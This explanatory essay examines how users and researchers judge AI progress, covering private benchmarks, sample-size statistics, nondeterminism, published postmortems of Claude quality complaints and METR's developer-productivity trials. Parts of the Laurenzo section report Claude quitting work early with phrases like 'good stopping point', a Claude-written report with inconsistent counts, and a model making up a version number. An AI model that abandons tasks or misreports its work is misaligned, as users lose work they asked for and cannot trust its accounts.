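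Kagi, a subscription search engine, took the opposite approach and kept its questions off the web. They are short puzzles, such as working out what happens to a word when each letter moves along the keyboard. But three of them appeared in a public forum discussion in 2025. One participant objected that future models would now train on them, and another replied that publishing questions without answers does little harm. The second participant is mostly right, but people tend to post solutions to interesting puzzles they see online. Kagi also has to send its questions to the AI companies every time it runs the test. Its scores are probably less affected by training on the questions than the pelican results are, but outsiders cannot check them by rerunning the test, as they can with Willison's prompt.

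### Valentine's security tests

Dean Valentine's complaint of March 2025 is the best-documented case of a personal test set clashing with public benchmarks. According to Romero's *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (2025), the complaint first appeared on the blog of Valentine's company, ZeroPath, and then went viral on the forum LessWrong.

Valentine wrote that almost no public benchmark covered his firm's work on large code bases. Existing tests used isolated blocks of code or tiny applications, while his models had to navigate more code than they could read at once and infer what an application was meant to protect. His firm therefore kept its own benchmark. In 2024 it switched some tasks from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scores quickly approached the top. The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed 3.6, brought only a minor gain,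 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a smaller one. OpenAI's new reasoning models made no significant difference to the scores or to his developers' ability to find bugs. Other AI start-up founders told him they had seen the same thing.

Valentine considered three explanations. Companies might be training on the test answers, benchmarks might resemble exams too closely to predict useful work, or models might have learned to sound clever. When his firm, ZeroPath, asked for flaws that an attacker could actually reach, models kept listing merely possible ones, as if a developer had asked for comments in a chat window. A model with that habit could get better at finding flaws and still be no more useful to the firm.

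His account is stronger evidence than an ordinary impression because he tried many models on the same work and was nervous about publishing in case the result reflected badly on his team. But he gave no scores and did not say how many tasks the benchmark had.

One commenter replied by asking whether the benchmark had become too easy, since a model that already passes nearly everything leaves little room for a better one to score higher. Another suggested that the tasks were too hard. If they would take a professional many hours, models could improve a great deal on shorter jobs and still fail. Both explanations can't be right about the same tasks, and the missing scores would have shown which was closer.

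Several people blamed the harness, which ZeroPath had built around earlier models. A developer doing similar security work had seen the same pattern on a benchmark his team trusted, but could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or his team had not yet learned how to prompt them. An OpenAI employee who worked on evaluation replied that the progress was narrow, and that the evidence of gains was overwhelming in mathematics and tightly specified programming but weaker for broader tasks. This reading fits Valentine's observations even if no one cheated.

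Since then, evidence from the same field has mostly pointed to progress. Michigan Public reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, noticed an improvement in early 2026. LWN, which covers free software, found that many open-source maintainers were describing better AI-written security reports, and noted that these maintainers probably had no financial reason to praise the models. According to *vulns and llms*, a post from a software-security project, most such reports were poor in 2025, but those of 2026 usually contained a real bug. Someone who was using OpenAI's newest Codex models to find flaws later replied to Valentine's post that the situation was completely different.

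Maintainers only see the reports that people choose to send, so reports could also improve because of better harnesses or more careful users. ZeroPath says its scanner had found 170 valid bugs in curl by October 2025, before Stenberg noticed a general improvement. Tests by the security company Forescout come closer to a measurement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, 55% of the models Forescout tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research, and a year later all the tested models completed it. Some of that rise could come from weak models leaving the market.

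Valentine's company has also published its own test. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a public collection of 435 faulty functions (short pieces of a program), each paired with its repaired version. The model got a pair right if it reported at least one flaw in the faulty version and none in the repaired one. GPT-4 had scored 12.9% in a 2024 study. Opus 4.6 scored 13.6% when the prompt asked only for a list of flaws, and 23.2% when it had to justify each flaw at length and consult a second AI agent. Depending on the prompt, the results would suggest either almost no progress in two years or a near doubling of performance. Walker calls the comparison with GPT-4 very rough, because the earlier study had asked only for a yes or a no.

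ZeroPath has since argued that the harness matters more than the model. Walker's numbers partly support this, but the company sells a harness. In July 2026, Valentine helped introduce CatastropheBench, in which agents try to break into important software through undiscovered flaws. ZeroPath reported that current models scored zero. Valentine's first benchmark may have been too easy to show progress, and this one will not show any until a model succeeds.

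### How many tasks it takes

Small test sets can miss real progress as easily as they can suggest progress that isn't there. If an old model passes 10 of 20 tasks and a new one passes 14 of 20 others, the new model appears to be 20 percentage points better, but the standard error of that difference is again about 15 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −10 to +50 points, a range that includes both a slight decline and a very large improvement.

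The number of tasks needed to detect a real rise from 50% to 70% is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90 per model

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect the rise four times out of five. This assumes that the two models get separate, independent samples of tasks. With 20 tasks each, the power is only about 26%, so a user would usually miss a real improvement of this size. A rise from 50% to 60% would take about 380 tasks per model, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

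A participant in the discussion of Valentine's post cited the Kagi scores as evidence that models were still getting better. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.2%. Valentine had found little improvement between these two models. The gaps between scores suggest that the test had about 62 questions, in which case the models got 27 and 33 right. If these results are treated as separate samples, the interval for the gain runs from about −8 to +27 points. The scores can't show whether Valentine was wrong about that upgrade. Without knowing the size of his benchmark, nobody can tell whether "no significant difference" meant that the models had stopped improving or that he had too few tasks to detect it.

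When both models get the same 20 tasks, a task that both pass or both fail doesn't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the tasks where they differ. The new model's 14 passes might include all 10 of the old model's. If the models were equally good, each of the four differences would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but it would take six differences, all favouring the same model, to get below the usual 5% threshold. The new model could also have reached the same total by gaining six tasks and losing two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. A tester should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the totals.

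Testing both models on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If only the new model passes on 25% of tasks and only the old one passes on 5%, the sum of 0.46 in the formula above falls to 0.30 − 0.20², or 0.26. The tester then needs about 51 shared tasks instead of 90 separate ones for each model.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow even if nobody has changed anything. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token. Chat products normally pick at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

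Even then the answers can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

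The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. When He and colleagues rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

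Two answers can be worded differently and both be correct, as with the two birthplaces. But in longer work, an early difference can lead an agent to open another file or try another method. Walker ran each version of the security test three times. With the second agent, Opus 4.6 got between 23.1% and 25.3% of the pairs right each time, but the pairs it got right varied. It got 175 right at least once and only 49 in all three runs. From these figures, someone who tried one of the 435 pairs yesterday and again today would see a different result about 19% of the time. If a new model had come out overnight, they would probably attribute the difference to it.

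Comparisons between models can confuse differences between the models with variation between runs. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study by the security firm Echo in which three models searched the same code in the same harness. They found 121 distinct possible flaws, of which 100 were each found by only one model and one was found by all three. The models may well have different strengths, but repeated runs of a single model could also produce different lists. Testers would need such runs to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

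Repeating each task reduces this kind of luck, but it can't make up for having few tasks. Suppose a model passes half of all tasks on average, and half of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck within them. Its score on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. Running each task five times reduces that to 9, and further repetition can't reduce it below about 8. Running 100 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 5. Repetition is still worthwhile for a user who needs the model to succeed every time, or who only cares about those 20 tasks.

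### What a tester must record

Someone who wants others to check a result, or wants to repeat the test in a year, should keep:

- the exact prompt, with any files, earlier messages, saved memories and standing instructions that the model received
- the full name of the model version, the product and plan, and the date, since a provider can change what runs under an unchanged name
- the reasoning effort, the temperature if the product shows it, the harness and its version, the tools, and any limit on time or cost
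- the rule for passing, written before the first run, and whether the person applying it knew which model had produced the answer
- the number of attempts at each task and the result of every one, including those the tester gave up on
- any hints or corrections the tester gave along the way
- the complete answers and, for agents, the transcripts.

Walker's test meets most of these requirements. The report gives the model's settings and the number of runs, and ZeroPath published the code and data. Walker used Opus 4.6 to decide whether the findings matched the known flaws, and 98% of the 52 decisions he checked agreed with an expert's. An outsider with some programming skill could run the same test on the next model. However, the functions came from real software whose flaws and repairs were already public, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. Valentine's private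 benchmark was less exposed to that problem. A firm that can't publish its tasks can still publish the rest of this record, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the tasks.

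## Complaints that a model got worse, and what was found

Users who keep careful records can show that a model's answers have changed, but they usually can't find out why, because the model runs on the provider's servers. In a few cases, the provider or outside researchers have investigated users' complaints and published their findings, so readers can compare what users believed with what the investigators reported.

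### GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. Some suspected OpenAI of lowering its quality to save on computing, which OpenAI denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared fixed versions of GPT-4 from March and June on the same questions, which was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions to developers.

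*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its best-known test used a prompt that asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. The June version did much worse. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the paper as proof of what they had noticed themselves.

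Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers, which have smaller factors, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the original test used only primes, a change in how the model guessed looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. The programming test had a similar weakness, since Chen and colleagues had checked whether the model's output would run as a program but not whether the code was correct. The June version often failed because it had started adding text around its code.

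A revised version of the paper added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the March version seemed to have a skill that the June version lacked, but that skill could have been just checking the last digit. The new composites were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that labeled those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

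Both pairs of tests confirmed one change. The June version no longer followed the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to about four. The instruction had raised the March version's score by 24 percentage points but raised the June version's by almost nothing, so anyone who relied on that wording would have noticed a real difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. By capability they meant what a model can do with some suitable prompt, and by behaviour what it does with a particular one. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the first stage of training, and that later updates mostly alter behaviour. That premise holds less well now, because companies use reinforcement learning after pre-training to make models better at programming.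 The distinction is still useful, because a user whose old prompts stop working may think the model has declined when a new prompt would restore the results. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) attributed the difference to the need for slightly different prompts. They had already acknowledged that this is little comfort to someone whose workflow has just stopped working.

The dispute did not settle whether the original complaints were right, since they were about ordinary use, not prime numbers. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that users were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that OpenAI changed its models without release notes, so users could not check their impressions against a list of changes. Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

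### Three bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had gotten worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but they became more frequent, and the company opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models.

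Starting on 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

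Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally made the software choose tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer. The other could make the software discard the most probable next token. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

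The misrouting bug explains how honest users could contradict one another. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all the requests go to the wrong servers. If each request were misrouted independently, about 55% of people would get at least one bad answer, and fewer than 1% would get more than three. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. In the extreme case, where all of a person's requests go to one server, eight people would have a faulty model all day and would probably be told they were using it badly, while the other 992 would notice nothing.

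Users' experiences also depended on how they accessed the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company using Claude through Google could truthfully report no change in the same week that a Claude Code subscriber struggled to get work done.

Comparing plans, settings and prompts would not have resolved all of these disagreements. Two equally skilled people could have kept every detail a user can record the same and still got different results, because neither could see which server had answered. Feldman's advice to suspend judgement when equals disagree would have been reasonable for both, even though both had correctly reported on the service they received.

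Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average can also hide a fault that affects few people. If misrouting lowered the success rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the overall average would have dropped by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect a change that small. Someone whose requests kept going to the wrong server would have experienced the full 20-point drop, so that person's impression could have been better evidence of a fault than the company's tests.

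Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the failures people described. They could see that complaints jumped on 29 August, but they did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change to the servers.

Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. If its account is accurate, users were right that the service had got worse but wrong to suspect that Anthropic had done it deliberately to save money. Outsiders can't check the account, because only Anthropic can inspect the servers. Its admission of three embarrassing bugs is fairly convincing, since a company has little reason to invent them. The denial is weaker evidence, because a company that was quietly saving money might have said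 the same thing.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* described weeks of complaints about Claude Code on X, GitHub and Reddit. Many users again suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude, whether to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a more powerful model. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes.

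On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes worked so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits. A message in the program announced the change, and most users kept the new default. But one commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, noticed it only when the output got worse, and lost about a day's work. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

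The second change was meant to make Claude Code respond faster when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it kept deleting earlier reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working without a record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, tests and staff who used the program all missed the bug. An unrelated change also hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it, and they took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

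On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but in one evaluation from a later, broader set, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Willison (2026) noted that the faults were in the harness, not the models. Developers who used the same models directly through the API should have seen no change. Within Claude Code, people who had set the effort to high themselves would not have been affected by the lower default, and people who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug. Anthropic observed that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline.

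### Laurenzo's log files

The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD. She filed it on GitHub on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post connected the GitHub account to her. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

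Her complaint included measurements. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026), a practitioner's blog post on the episode, credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) examines 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which recorded 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often.

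Vanik also estimated how much the model was reasoning. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning in early March, but each block of reasoning still carried a code whose size closely tracked the length of the text. By this measure, the typical block was already 67% shorter in late February than at the start of February.

These figures are much better evidence than a feeling that Claude had become lazy, but the baseline is weak. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, and the percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, against about 15,000 in the bad one. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first days of the baseline must come from an earlier model. The user's work had also changed, from between one and three sessions at a time in February to often more than five in March, spread over ten projects. Claude might read fewer files per edit on some projects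 than on others even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

Another figure came from a script that stopped Claude from giving up early by searching its messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and forcing it to continue. The script was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik or his colleagues added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, so a script written in March could not have caught anything in February. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison.

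Claude wrote the report, and readers can find some of its mistakes without seeing the logs. The report counts 173 phrases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day adds up to 176. It also gives a 642% rise in how often the user wrote "simplest", a figure consistent with four uses before 8 March and 19 after. Agent Hypervisor then repeated the 642% as a change in the model's vocabulary. These errors don't undermine the count of file reads, but they suggest that nobody checked the report carefully before it spread.

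### Which of her claims held up

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed what users saw but not how the model reasoned. Log files would not contain the hidden text, so Claude might have mistaken its absence for a lack of reasoning when it analysed them. This is a good answer to the claim that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't explain why the estimated amount of reasoning and the number of file reads had both fallen in February, before Claude Code hid anything.

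Cherny offered another explanation for the earlier fall. On 9 February, Claude Code had adopted "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides at each step how long to reason. He also mentioned the lower default effort, but that change came in March, too late to explain the fall.

Later, Cherny read five transcripts that another user had submitted. All the sessions had run at high effort, so the new default could not have caused the problem. In the steps where Claude had made something up, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, while the steps with long reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did and reported that the results were still poor.

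| Claim in the complaint | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse at complex engineering work | Supported: two of the three faults were present before Laurenzo filed her complaint |
| Claude reasoned less | Partly supported: Anthropic lowered the default effort, and a bug discarded earlier reasoning |
| The decline began in February | Left open: the earliest fault in the postmortem dates from 4 March |
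| The decline was linked to the hiding of reasoning | Contradicted: Cherny called this a change to the display only |
| Anthropic reasoned less for users when its servers were busy | Denied, without data that outsiders could check |

The February decline is the most important gap in the explanation. File reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week of February to 2.8 in the third, so most of the drop came before any fault that Anthropic confirmed. Adaptive thinking, the new model or a change in the user's projects could be responsible. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the bug that discarded reasoning may have produced what Cherny saw in the five transcripts. That is possible for sessions after 26 March, but the bug can't explain the February decline.

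Some people reported a decline outside Claude Code, where none of the three faults should have affected them. One person who replied to bcherny had used Claude since December in a different harness that had hardly changed, and found the models unusable by April. Another had noticed the same thing through GitHub's Copilot. Their posts contain no measurements that would show whether Anthropic's list of causes is incomplete or these users were mistaken, perhaps because they had read so many complaints.

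Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it chose medium effort knowing that the results would be slightly worse, and Cherny mentioned cost as well as speed in defending the choice. Users who said that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude were therefore partly right about what the company did. They had no good evidence that it was saving computing power for Mythos, and Anthropic denied this, according to Axios.

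People can attribute a sound measurement to the wrong cause even while correcting an earlier mistake. The blog Agent Hypervisor describes Sean Swanson's analysis of 119,866 requests, which found that from 6 March Claude Code mostly kept saved conversation data for five minutes instead of an hour. This could use up a subscriber's allowance faster. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was intentional. After the postmortem, the blog withdrew this explanation and blamed the bug that discarded reasoning, but that bug began 20 days after the change Swanson had measured.

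### Complaints that turned out to be unfounded

Anthropic's two postmortems can't show how often complaints are justified. A company has little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing wrong, and people are more likely to remember complaints that proved correct. Published postmortems would also leave out faults that a provider fixed quietly or never found.

Some parts of the investigated complaints turned out to be wrong when someone tested them. Many Claude users believed quality was worst during American working hours. Vanik checked this against the log files and found the reverse for the weeks after 8 March. In those weeks, the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours. The report still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, because the best hour of the day had 8.8 times as much reasoning as the worst, compared with 2.6 times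 before 8 March. But the figure for the best hour came from only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is again about 2.6.

Other users saw no decline. One who gave Claude small, narrowly defined tasks rarely ran into the problems that others described. Short tasks with frequent checks would have exposed this user to less of the damage, so this doesn't refute the complaints. Another user pointed out in the discussion under bcherny's reply that people had been making such complaints since GPT-4 without offering proof, even though their old conversations were still in their chat histories. This commenter thought that expectations rise as a new model becomes familiar. That may well explain many complaints, but a user whose expectations had risen could also have been using a faulty server.

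### Faults and long-term progress

Noticing a fault is easier than measuring progress, because a fault can appear overnight, before the user's tasks, skill or standards have had time to change. Someone who correctly noticed that Claude had become forgetful in late March has shown that they can detect sudden changes, but this is only weak evidence that they can judge how much models have improved over a year.

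In its investigation's one direct comparison of models, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the code changes that had caused the reasoning bug, along with the surrounding code. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug. The comparison covered one task, and Anthropic did not say how many times it ran each model.

Faults and changed defaults can also distort a user's view of a trend. Someone who never changed the settings would have used Opus 4.6 at medium effort for most of March. After Anthropic's corrections, Opus 4.7 ran by default at "xhigh" effort, which is above high. If that person compared Opus 4.6 in late March with Opus 4.7 in May, they would probably credit the new model with improvements that came partly from the higher effort and the fix for the reasoning bug. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 in February with Opus 4.7 in its first four days might have seen little progress, because the new model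 was then under instructions to be brief.

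## Experiments and surveys on how well users judge their own gains

People who say that AI has made them faster are comparing how long a job took with their guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Researchers can estimate the time without AI by letting people use AI on some jobs and not on others. METR has run two trials of this kind with experienced programmers, and in the first it also asked them how much they thought AI had helped.

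The trials measure productivity, or how much people get done in a given time with the tools they have. Productivity and capability can change separately. A more capable model may not save any time if people spend longer checking its work, and people can become more productive with the same model as they learn to use it.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. One participant, who blogs as domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

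Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and logged their time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each.

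Because the developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, AI could not influence which jobs went into which group. By chance, the jobs with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues found that jobs took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Hardly anyone had expected this:

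| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken 80. The evidence for a slowdown is not very strong, since the confidence interval almost reaches zero. The evidence that the developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even if AI had added only 2% to the time, their estimate of a 20% saving would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

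### Why the developers did not notice

These developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which no one can observe on a single job.

The developers could not have learned much about the slowdown from their own experience. Each completed about 15 jobs, roughly eight with AI and eight without, that took from minutes to hours. If the standard deviation of the times was as large as their average, the difference between the average times of two groups of eight would have a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/8), or 50% of the overall average. Even a developer with a perfect memory could not have detected a 19% slowdown against that much variation. The researchers could detect it because they pooled the results of all 16 developers and corrected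 for the difficulty of each job.

However, chance would produce errors in both directions, and these developers were too optimistic on average. The screen recordings may explain why. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the model's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker, although the trial did not test this. The optimism probably also contributed to the slowdown, since developers who had realised that AI made them slower could have stopped using it.

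lmorchard, a blogger who had just spent a month on AI-assisted programming, wrote that the result directly contradicted his experience. He may well have been faster, because his work was different from theirs. But the participants had the same experience of being faster, so that feeling doesn't count for much against the measurement.

### How far the result generalises

These developers knew their code unusually well, which left AI less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar. One developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

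The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the objection that the developers were slowed by lack of practice, but it does not rule out an improvement after several hundred hours.

The developers may also have done more than each task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though a difference that large could be due to chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

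The study's most important limit is its date, because models have improved a great deal since early 2025. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code, so a more reliable model could turn the loss into a gain. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about programmers today. The finding that skilled people misjudged the effect of a tool they had used for weeks is less likely to go out of date, because users of better models still cannot see how long the same job would have taken without them.

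Despite the slowdown in early 2025, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without human help in preliminary tests on several of the same projects. They typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Someone could have honestly demonstrated the model solving one of these jobs in the same month that it slowed down the project's own developer.

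### How confidence in AI undermined the second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when many programmers had moved from tools like Cursor to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

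Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The estimate has moved 37 points since the first trial, from +19% to −18%. If we treat the two as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. But only some of the original developers came back, and they had newer models, different harnesses and more practice, so the change in their productivity doesn't measure the change in the models' capability.

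METR considers the data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

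A trial can miss a large saving if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so the whole list takes 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial because they would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

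The people most convinced by their own experience therefore contributed least to METR's trial, which could have confirmed it. Social media may have the opposite gap, with unimpressed users missing from the evidence. An outsider who sees only the published 4% might conclude that the enthusiasts are deluded, but the enthusiasts can reply, with some justification, that METR did not study people like them.

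METR says its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. This is reasonable, but it depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up most, and in the first trial their expectations about AI were wrong on average. The developers held back tasks on which they expected large savings, and nobody measured whether AI would have saved that time. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have stayed away because of the lower pay, not because they had become attached to AI.

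Agents also made time harder to measure. In the first trial, developers could at least report how long they had worked on a task. In the second, many started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If the agent ran for an hour and needed ten minutes of attention, it is unclear which time the developer should report.

METR is considering several new designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could give everyone the same tasks so that nobody can hold any back, but fixed tasks would be less like the developers' real work. It could also assign some people to use AI for everything and others to do without it. That would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to it, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

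### Doing things faster and doing more that matters

Even someone who judged time savings perfectly could overstate how much AI had helped, because people change what they do once AI makes some kinds of work faster. METR (2026) explained this in a note on measuring productivity, and the following example is based on one of the note's cases.

Suppose a programmer works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. The programmer spends half the day on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the programmer still divides the day equally, producing four documents and four code changes. There are three ways to describe the gain:

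- The old day's work now takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of eight, so the programmer does it 1.67 times as fast.
- The new day's work would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, so the programmer does it three times as fast.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen from √(4 × 0.8) to √(4 × 4), or by a factor of 2.24.

All three figures describe the same programmer and the same model. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always falls between the other two. One of these assumptions is that people know how much time AI saves them on each task, but the developers in the first trial did not know this.

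People who look at today's output and ask how long it would once have taken will arrive at the highest of the three figures. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, its staff have used AI to build an interactive diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Programming the diagram by hand might have taken days, but nobody would have spent that long on it. People who count those days as time saved will report a huge increase in speed from something of little use.

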